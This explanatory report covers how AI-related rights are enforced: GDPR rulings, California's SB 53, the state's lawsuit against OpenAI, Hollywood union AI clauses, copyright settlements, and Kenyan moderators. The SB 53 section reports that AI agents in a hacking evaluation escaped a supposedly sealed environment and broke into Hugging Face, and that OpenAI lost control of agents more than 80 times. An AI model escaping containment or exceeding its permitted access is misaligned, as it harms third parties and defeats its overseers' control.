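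In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their own data led to the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

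In both cases judges strengthened a law without any change to its text, whereas the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act that way. People have also used Article 22 to challenge human reviews that were only nominal. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role. Uber didn't fully comply, and six months later another Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

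Governments have since started to narrow the rule. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that limits the strict version mostly to decisions using sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### The first tests of SB 53

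California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Unlike BIPA, it gives individuals no right to sue over noncompliance, as National Law Review notes, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. When the Midas Project concluded in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its safety plan, the group could complain but not sue.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI argued that the model couldn't act alone for long periods, but said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. An enforcer would therefore have to challenge both the company's reading of its own plan and its judgement of its own model. No fine appears to have followed.

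A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating AI agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, but one of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

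The Act counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI was not required to report an attack that lasted more than two days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments made before the bill passed limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

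Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind about the risk. It may also have expected a stricter law anyway and wanted to help write it, or wanted its competitors to face the same duties.

The public can't tell how often developers report the incidents that do count. The reports are closed to public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first summary isn't due until 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law is meant to let developers design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. A threshold that misses the most serious known incident is therefore a large gap.

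### California turns to older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the state's public nuisance law, which uses a definition of nuisance from 1872 and is more often applied to things like pollution.

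The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

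OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It denied stonewalling and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta had a practical reason to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the remedies the state wants include an order to end the unsafe practices and the surrender of any profits from them, according to a summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026). The state also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. That would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted only the 80 incidents, but it could reach billions if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

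Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first.

The suit is evidence that a developer can face enforcement even when the law written for AI developers doesn't apply. In January 2026, Bonta had also used existing state laws to order xAI to stop its chatbot producing sexualised images of real people. But broad laws give developers little advance notice of what they must do. A judge will have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent, and OpenAI can contest the case at every step.

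### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Regulators often depend on employees to tell them what a company has done. SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to address it. If the company retaliates, they can sue, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that they can win only a court order and legal fees. The final Act doesn't protect contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

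In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but gave no details.

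Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The three also wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

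Outsiders can't determine which account is right because OpenAI holds the evidence. The researchers appealed to the company's safety committees and the public. Neither their letter nor OpenAI's statement, as reporters described them, relied on a whistleblower law, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

SB 53 might not have helped them much. METR isn't on the Act's list of people an employee may report to. Korbak's internal warnings could qualify, but he would have to show that he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If he also showed that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. That rule favours the employee, but the remedy doesn't include lost pay. California's general whistleblower law does allow damages,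 though it mainly protects people who report that an employer is breaking the law.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up, regardless of who is right about the reasons for them. Bonta's November lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### Breaches that never become cases

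The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often companies break a rule. Lawyers filed hundreds of BIPA cases a year after the 2019 ruling, compared with almost none before 2015, because the ruling made old violations worth suing over, not because companies had suddenly begun scanning fingerprints without consent. If lawyers now file fewer cases about time clocks, employers may have started using consent forms, or each claim may be worth less.

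People also sue only over what they can discover. White Castle's workers knew they had scanned their fingers, Facebook users saw suggested names on their screens, and journalists exposed Clearview. A rejected applicant has no comparable sign that a tool ranked her. BIPA's record therefore doesn't show that a private right of action would have helped the accountant in Denver as much, although that right would have given a lawyer a reason to investigate.

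A settlement does not show how strong the claims were. Facebook might have paid 9% of the minimum damages because it thought it had a 9% chance of losing, or because it expected to lose but thought the judge would award only about $94 a person. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its system had broken the law.

BIPA cases rarely go to trial. The first to reach a jury did so in October 2022, 14 years after the Act passed. Jurors found that the railway BNSF had taken truck drivers' fingerprints without proper consent 45,600 times, and the court entered judgment for $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, but BNSF settled for $75 million before it took place.

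## Rights-holders who can bargain: unions and copyright owners

The people who sued Facebook under BIPA won money, but they had no practical way to leave the site together to force it to change. Hollywood's writers and actors can stop work together, and publishers can refuse to license their books. If bargaining power makes protections last, these groups' protections should be among the most durable.

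### What the 2023 strikes won

Screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT was released. The studios said it was too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). The writers' strike lasted 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike that July for 118 days. Both strikes ended with AI clauses in the contracts.

The Writers Guild of America's guide *Know Your Rights* (2026) lists the AI clauses in the writers' contract with studios. AI doesn't count as a writer, so a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio must tell her if any material it gives her was generated by AI, and it can't require her to use AI software. But the contract didn't settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI, and the Guild only reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

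The actors' clauses mostly cover digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio generally needs the performer's consent to make and use one, and has to pay her.

These clauses bind the studios, which are mostly deployers. They affect developers through sales, much as Colorado's letter does. A developer can't easily sell a studio a script generator as a way to avoid paying for first drafts if the contract makes the studio pay for them anyway.

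### Why a contract that expires can protect people

A clause in a union contract can be harder to remove than a statute, even though the contract expires every few years and a statute lasts until it is repealed. A studio that tries to drop the clause when the contract expires risks a strike, while a company that campaigns against a statute risks little more than the cost of the campaign.

Suppose dropping the AI clauses would save the studios $200 million a year, or $800 million over a four-year contract, and a strike costs them $20 million a day. They would save money overall only if the strike ended within 40 days, and the actors' strike lasted almost three times as long. Strikers lose income too, so the threat of a strike works only if the studios believe members would stay on strike.

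Each contract renewal also gives the union a chance to update terms that have fallen behind the technology. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argues that collective bargaining adapts quickly to new technology, according to Diario Libre's *Hollywood exige frenar la clonación de actores con IA* (2026).

The strength of the threat depends on how much the studios need the people making it. If AI let studios keep producing during a strike, so that the strike cost them $5 million a day, members in this example would have to stay out for 160 days to have the same effect.

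### The first renewal

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers reached a deal after roughly three weeks of talks, PBS reported. Crabtree-Ireland credited the 2023 strikes with resetting relations with the studios, according to TAG24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*.

The writers kept all their AI protections from 2023. The actors strengthened theirs, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows.

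| Situation | Actors' 2023 contract | Actors' 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| A studio makes a replica from existing footage, without scanning the actor | Unclear | The usual protections for replicas apply |
| A studio uses a replica to dub her performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| A studio uses a replica that it didn't make itself | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the minimum daily rate, plus payments for reuse |
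| A studio alters a scene with a replica, within what was "scripted" | No further consent needed | The same, but only a script she received by her last day on the scene counts |

Most of these changes close gaps that opened as the technology improved or that studios could have exploited. A legislature could make the same corrections, but it isn't required to revisit a law every few years.

The new contract also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs her consent and she could have refused to work. This clause protects the union's bargaining power, because a strike would cost studios much less if they could finish their films with replicas.

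The unions made concessions too. Their contracts usually last three years, but the studios wanted four. SAG-AFTRA accepted the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile, according to its *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and 91% of voting members approved the deal. Over twelve years, four-year contracts give a union three renewals instead of four. That is a real disadvantage because the technology changes so fast; ChatGPT was less than four years old when these contracts began.

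The WGA also had to weigh AI against members' other needs. The writers' health fund was running short, and the union made it a focus of the talks. The union won $280 million in new contributions from the companies, but members will pay higher premiums and need higher earnings to qualify for coverage.

Both unions won very little on AI training. If a studio licenses scripts or performances to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union and discuss the licence if asked. Neither union can veto the licence or claim a fixed share of the money. The actors' version covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for publicly available systems, so a studio could apparently train its own private model without giving notice. The directors' union also won new transparency about training licences, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective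 Bargaining Talks* (2026).

### Arbitration and synthetic actors

If a screenwriter thinks a studio has broken the contract, her union can file a grievance, so she doesn't have to sue. If the union and the studio can't settle it, an arbitrator decides. The union has its own lawyers and deals with studios repeatedly, and it can pursue a breach that one writer would be afraid to raise.

The clearest example so far is at Politico, where journalists ratified a contract in 2024 that required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published live AI summaries of political events and launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. An arbitrator found that both broke the contract, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration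 on AI protections* (2025). The decision came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, and the union's announcement mentions no damages. Still, the journalists got a ruling on the substance of an AI clause within about two years of winning it, which few holders of statutory rights against AI have done.

Hollywood's hardest disputes are likely to concern synthetics, AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy any identifiable performer. The best known is Tilly Norwood, which the London studio Particle6 introduced in 2025. In July 2026 the studio announced a film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. SAG-AFTRA says the character's makers trained it on actors' work without permission or payment, and has warned producers who signed the union's contract that they must notify it and bargain if they use synthetics (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut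 amid controversy*).

The union had been expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would have made a producer using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. The studios refused, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Under the compromise, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role must show that the performer adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than a human actor's fee.

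The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so producers could end up writing a standard justification for each synthetic, much like the paperwork Edelman found in American workplaces. But an arbitrator makes the final decision. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and a producer with actors and a sound stage booked may prefer to avoid the delay.

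The clause doesn't bind producers who never signed the contract. The union depends on legislators in those cases, and New York and California have passed laws that require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Book authors have no equivalent contract with AI developers, so they have relied on copyright. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that building a central library from pirated copies was not fair use, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains.

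US copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books the case eventually covered, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before fees and costs. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about 6.8% of the fund, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

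To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The settlement covered about one book for every 15 pirated copies, though many of those copies were duplicates. Several Italian publishers and some authors with unregistered books asked to be included, but the judge refused, noting that they could still sue separately. However, an owner who didn't register in time usually can't claim the fixed damages, so a lawsuit over one book would probably cost far more than it recovered.

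The settlement punished piracy but did not restrict training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it said none of its commercial models had been trained on them. An author whose novel Anthropic bought and scanned gets nothing for that copy. Some objectors asked for licensing schemes, credit in the model's answers, or the deletion of models, but the judge held that these went beyond the settlement. Authors kept their right to sue over the models' outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

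Anthropic could afford the settlement. Investors had valued the company at $183 billion in the week it announced the deal, so $1.5 billion was less than 1% of its value.

### Fair use and the price of a licence

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Meta's training on books was fair use on the evidence before him. But he warned that a flood of AI-generated books could harm the market for human-written ones, and that authors with better evidence of this might win.

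The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, so Ross trained its tool on memos that a contractor had built from about 25,000 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Ross could have trained on the judicial opinions themselves, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying".

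The ruling gives authors only limited help. Ross's tool found existing passages and didn't write new text, so the court left generative AI for another case, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, nevertheless argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning should worry generative AI companies. The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which was still pending in November, directly concerns generative AI. The Trump administration has said it believes training doesn't violate copyright, but it has left the decision to the courts.

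The appeals court also counted the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Every licence a developer buys is therefore evidence that unlicensed copying costs the owner a sale. Developers call this circular, since they owe a licence fee only if their copying isn't fair use. But if other courts agree with the appeals court, owners who can bargain will both benefit from the legal right and strengthen it by selling licences.

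Large owners have signed many such licences. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* at least $20 million a year. Record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both companies. The settlements included licences for new products.

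A newspaper can still withhold next year's articles, at least if crawlers comply with its requests to stay away, but a novelist who publishes a book every four years has much less new work to withhold.

### Britain drops its preferred exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians released a silent album in protest, and newspapers campaigned against the plan on their front pages. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the Commons removed the requirement each time.

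The government received over 11,500 responses to its consultation. Of those who used the online survey, 3% supported the government's preferred option and 88% wanted stronger copyright protection, according to aicentral's *Becoming Ungovernable*. Respondents were not a random sample, and creative organisations had urged their members to respond. Still, the results made it hard for the government to claim public support, and it dropped the option in March 2026.

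AI companies had also opposed the plan because they thought an opt-out would restrict their access to data too much. The government would have found it harder to retreat if the whole industry had supported the plan.

The creative industries kept existing copyright law but won no new payments. That law may not apply to developers who train their models abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that it had taken place in Britain.

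### Creative workers with less to withhold

Union members and large publishers are a minority of the people whose work AI developers use. Most illustrators and translators are freelancers. In the United States, federal labour law excludes independent contractors, and those who agree on prices among themselves may violate antitrust law.

Voice actors have gained AI protections through a union contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes protections that cover replicas of a character's voice, even when that voice doesn't resemble the actor's natural one. An actor is also eligible for further payments if the studio alters her performance into a foreign language. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that a renewal the union put to a vote in October 2026 expands the AI protections.

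Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had no such contract. They recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They later sued the developer Lovo, alleging it had used the recordings to sell clones of their voices. In July 2025 a judge dismissed several of their federal claims but let others continue, including claims for breach of contract and violations of New York's privacy law. They may win, but they have to fund and prove a case that a union could have taken to arbitration.

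Surveys suggest that freelancers began losing income early. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 members in January 2024, and 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators reported that they had already lost work because of generative AI. Members hurt by AI may have been more likely to respond, and they couldn't always know why a client stopped offering them work.

Earnings records avoid some of these problems. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) compared freelancers on a large online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, freelancers in writing-related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, relative to those in less exposed occupations.

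A union contract might not have saved their income. Hollywood's contracts regulate how a studio treats the people it hires, but they don't require it to hire anyone. The WGA's AI clauses remain in force, but the union says a contraction in the industry has reduced writing jobs.

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* and found a gap between the protections they wanted and those that governments, companies and publishers offered. They also cite a 2024 survey of game developers in which 57% thought unionisation was important, but only 23% belonged to a union or said people discussed unionising at work.

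### Who receives the money

Some critics think stronger copyright mainly helps the companies that own copyrights. In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow argue that when a few companies control access to audiences, creators have to sign away whatever new rights they gain. Doctorow has since applied the argument to AI training. If an illustrator's only likely publisher insists on owning the training rights, a law that creates those rights enriches the publisher.

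The licensing deals partly support this. In 2024 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. HarperCollins asked the writers of selected non-fiction books for permission and offered them $2,500 each, half of what an AI company would pay for a three-year licence. Authors in the Anthropic settlement also generally share the money with their publishers.

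Licence fees, like costly audits, can also favour large developers over start-ups. Ross had gone out of business long before it lost its appeal.

Union contracts are less open to this criticism, because the minimum payment for a replica goes to the performer. But they mainly help people who already get union work. An actor looking for her first small role gains little from a rule on replicas if studios have fewer small roles to fill.

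### How much of this is bargaining power?

These groups had advantages besides the ability to withhold something. Copyright is centuries old, the public likes actors and novelists, and Anthropic's downloads left records that lawyers could obtain.

The Anthropic case is weak evidence for bargaining power. The authors couldn't withhold books that the company already had. Their threat was credible because the law set damages per work and let them sue together, much like BIPA. The authors left out of the settlement had just as much public sympathy and, in many cases, equally good evidence of copying, but most of them lacked a timely registration. The Ross ruling also owed more to old law than to new leverage. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

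The Hollywood strikes provide better evidence. Writers and actors were popular, organised and under contract before the strikes, yet the studios wouldn't negotiate over AI. The studios agreed to AI clauses after both groups had been on strike for months. AI also became much more prominent during those months, so the strikes may not explain the whole change, but it is hard to believe the studios would have conceded as much without them. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding that rights are better respected when an organisation can defend them.

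It is much less certain that the clauses will last, because they have survived only one renewal, when the studios gave up little by keeping them. The studios rejected the Tilly Tax partly because their use of synthetic actors was still hypothetical. By the time the contracts expire in the spring and summer of 2030, a convincing synthetic actor may cost a small fraction of a human actor's fee, which would give the studios much more to gain from dropping the clauses.

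## Rights-holders who cannot bargain

A studio that drops its AI clauses risks a strike, but an asylum seeker whom a border guard's software flags as a risk has nothing to withhold from the guard or the company that built the software. If protections lasted only because of bargaining power, people in her position would have almost no lasting protections. The five groups below all have little or no bargaining power, but they have fared very differently.

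| Rights-holder | What is written for them | Who can assert it | What happened when it cost a developer something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants in the EU | The AI Act's high-risk duties, with exceptions | Mainly data protection authorities | Legislators wrote the exceptions before any duty began |
| Moderators and data labellers in Kenya | Labour law and constitutional rights | The workers, with help from nonprofits | Meta fought the cases for years, and parliament passed a bill that may shield it |
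| Children | Consumer and product law, plus new chatbot laws | Parents and attorneys general | Developers settled and changed their products |
| The general public | OpenAI's charitable purpose | Two attorneys general | OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control but lifted the cap on investors' profits |
| AI systems | A few company pledges | Nobody | Hardly tested |

### Migrants at Europe's borders

The EU's AI Act lists border control among its high-risk uses, including lie detectors, software that estimates whether a traveller is a security or migration risk, and tools that help officials decide asylum and visa applications. Once the high-risk duties take effect, a person seriously affected by a decision made with these systems can ask the authority to explain the software's role in it. But the Act often protects people less at the border than elsewhere.

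| Protection | Usual rule | At the border |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads emotions | Banned in workplaces and schools | Allowed, with high-risk duties |
| Identifying people by their faces at a distance | Two people must confirm a match | EU or national law can waive this |
| Register of high-risk systems | Open to the public | Closed to the public |
| Older systems in public use | Must comply by August 2030 | AI in the EU's large migration databases has until the end of 2030 |

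Police forces get some of the same exceptions. The Act also restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but its preamble excludes border-control areas from the definition of a public place.

The closed register probably matters most. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries for police and migration systems. Other public bodies must also register a summary of how a system could affect people's rights, but border agencies don't have to. The researchers who studied New York's hiring law could at least start from a list of employers, while someone studying border software would have no public list of the systems in use.

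Governments have a reason to keep some things secret, since a smuggler who knew which signs a risk tool flags could coach people to avoid showing them. That justifies hiding how the tool works, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that the tool exists or which company sold it.

A migrant can complain to a supervisory authority, usually the data protection authority, but she may already be outside the EU or afraid that a complaint will hurt her application. National governments would normally be the obvious choice to act for people who can't defend themselves, but here they also run the borders and helped write the exceptions.

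Private organisations can sometimes defend the rights of people who cannot bargain for themselves. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, and Foxglove, a legal nonprofit, went to court over software that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped the tool before the hearing. The case relied on general equality law, so migrants can win without an AI-specific law if someone finds out about the tool and can pay for lawyers.

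### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

Developers also depend on people who label examples for their models to learn from. To build a safety filter for ChatGPT, OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama to have workers in Nairobi label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama also employed moderators to remove harmful posts from Facebook, and they have taken their claims furthest.

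Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He alleged poor working conditions and said he was fired for trying to form a union. A larger group sued in March 2023 after Sama laid them off, claiming that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed that October, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

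Meta argued that it had not employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024 (Kenya Law, 2024). It did not decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer, which it held was a question of fact for a full hearing.

In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination over a statement she had given on the company's behalf. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presented the order as a ruling for the workers. But their claims were still undecided when the case returned to court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

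The moderators had also won temporary orders in 2023 that halted the layoffs and required the companies to keep paying them. The Court of Appeal upheld the extension of these orders. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* accused Sama and Meta of continuing to violate the orders. If so, the orders gave the moderators little immediate help.

### A bill about who is responsible

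Less than two months after Meta lost its appeal, a bill on outsourcing appeared in Kenya's Senate. On 9 December 2024, President William Ruto said that Sama had approached him about its legal troubles. He announced that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take the company to court again (Business Day, *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech*, 2026).

The outsourcing bill was still in parliament. Two days after his speech, Ruto signed a different act with the same name, which EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes as covering banking, product standards and similar matters.

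Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the outsourcing bill, which would make an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about her contract. The company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that a client had benefited from her work. On its face, the clause makes the outsourcing company easier to sue, which is the opposite of what Ruto promised Sama.

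The benefit to Meta is less direct. The bill doesn't expressly exempt clients, and its definition of an employer is close to the existing one, so a judge could still find that Meta also employed the moderators. But if the law names the contractor as the responsible party, Meta will have a new argument that no one else is responsible. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the changes in effect free Meta and other clients of legal responsibility.

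A right to sue only the contractor could be worth very little, because a contractor that depends on one or two large clients may be unable to pay a large judgment, particularly after a client leaves. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). In the spring of 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs because Meta had ended a major contract.

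The government's supporters also had a reasonable case. allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* reported that Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, argued that the bill would bring remote and outsourced staff clearly within employment law. This could help someone who labels images from home for a company that denies employing her. Parliament could have given workers that protection and also stated that a client that controls their work shares responsibility for it. Tech workers asked for shared responsibility, while business groups wanted it to stay mainly with the contractor.

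Thirty-six petitioners tried to stop the bill in court. A judge dismissed their case in June 2026 because the bill wasn't yet law, according to Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August, and in late September it was awaiting Ruto's signature. The bill doesn't say how it applies to lawsuits already under way, so the parties would probably also dispute its effect on the moderators' cases.

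### Organising when the client can leave

Kenya's tech workers have tried to build an organisation like the one that protected Hollywood's actors. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

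Data labellers found it harder to organise because many of them work from home for online platforms. Ephantus Kanyugi, a labeller in Nairobi, told Arets (*Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*) that he at first earned at least $10 an hour on the platform Remotasks. As more people joined, his pay fell to about $2 for three hours' work. He and nine colleagues wanted to start a union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they founded an association instead in early 2025. Within a few months it had 800 members, most of whom kept their membership secret because they feared the platforms.

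A secret member can receive advice, but she can't openly threaten to stop work. The association has some influence. Kanyugi said that one employer, CloudFactory, was willing to offer longer contracts and better pay. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported that the association also wants collective agreements with the data companies. Those agreements would bind the contractors but not the developers, which set the budgets and could move their work to another country.

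That threat also affects governments. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Workers can't easily change this through elections, because many Kenyan job seekers may agree with the government and moderators from other African countries can't vote in Kenya.

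Gathimba writes about a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts attacked him. The High Court agreed to hear the case because Sama was reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petition was filed. That work therefore gave people in another country a court to go to. Meta told the court that Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. If companies learn from this to keep such work out of countries with assertive courts, the ruling may protect fewer people in future.

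Kenyan law could still improve. A bill introduced in October 2026 would let employees who say they were fired for union activity complain of unfair dismissal from their first day at work, according to Pulse Kenya's *MPs weigh bill to slash unfair dismissal wait time* (2026). Current law makes them wait 13 months. A broader AI bill has weaker prospects. iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that a Senate committee advised shelving it until the government finishes its AI policy, although a court has set a deadline of 13 May 2027 for a legal framework.

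### Children

Children can't vote or strike, and they rarely pay for the software they use, yet in the United States they have been better protected against AI developers than most adults have. A theory based only on bargaining power would predict weak protection for them.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a character on the company's chatbot service, Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those alleging that the product was defective.

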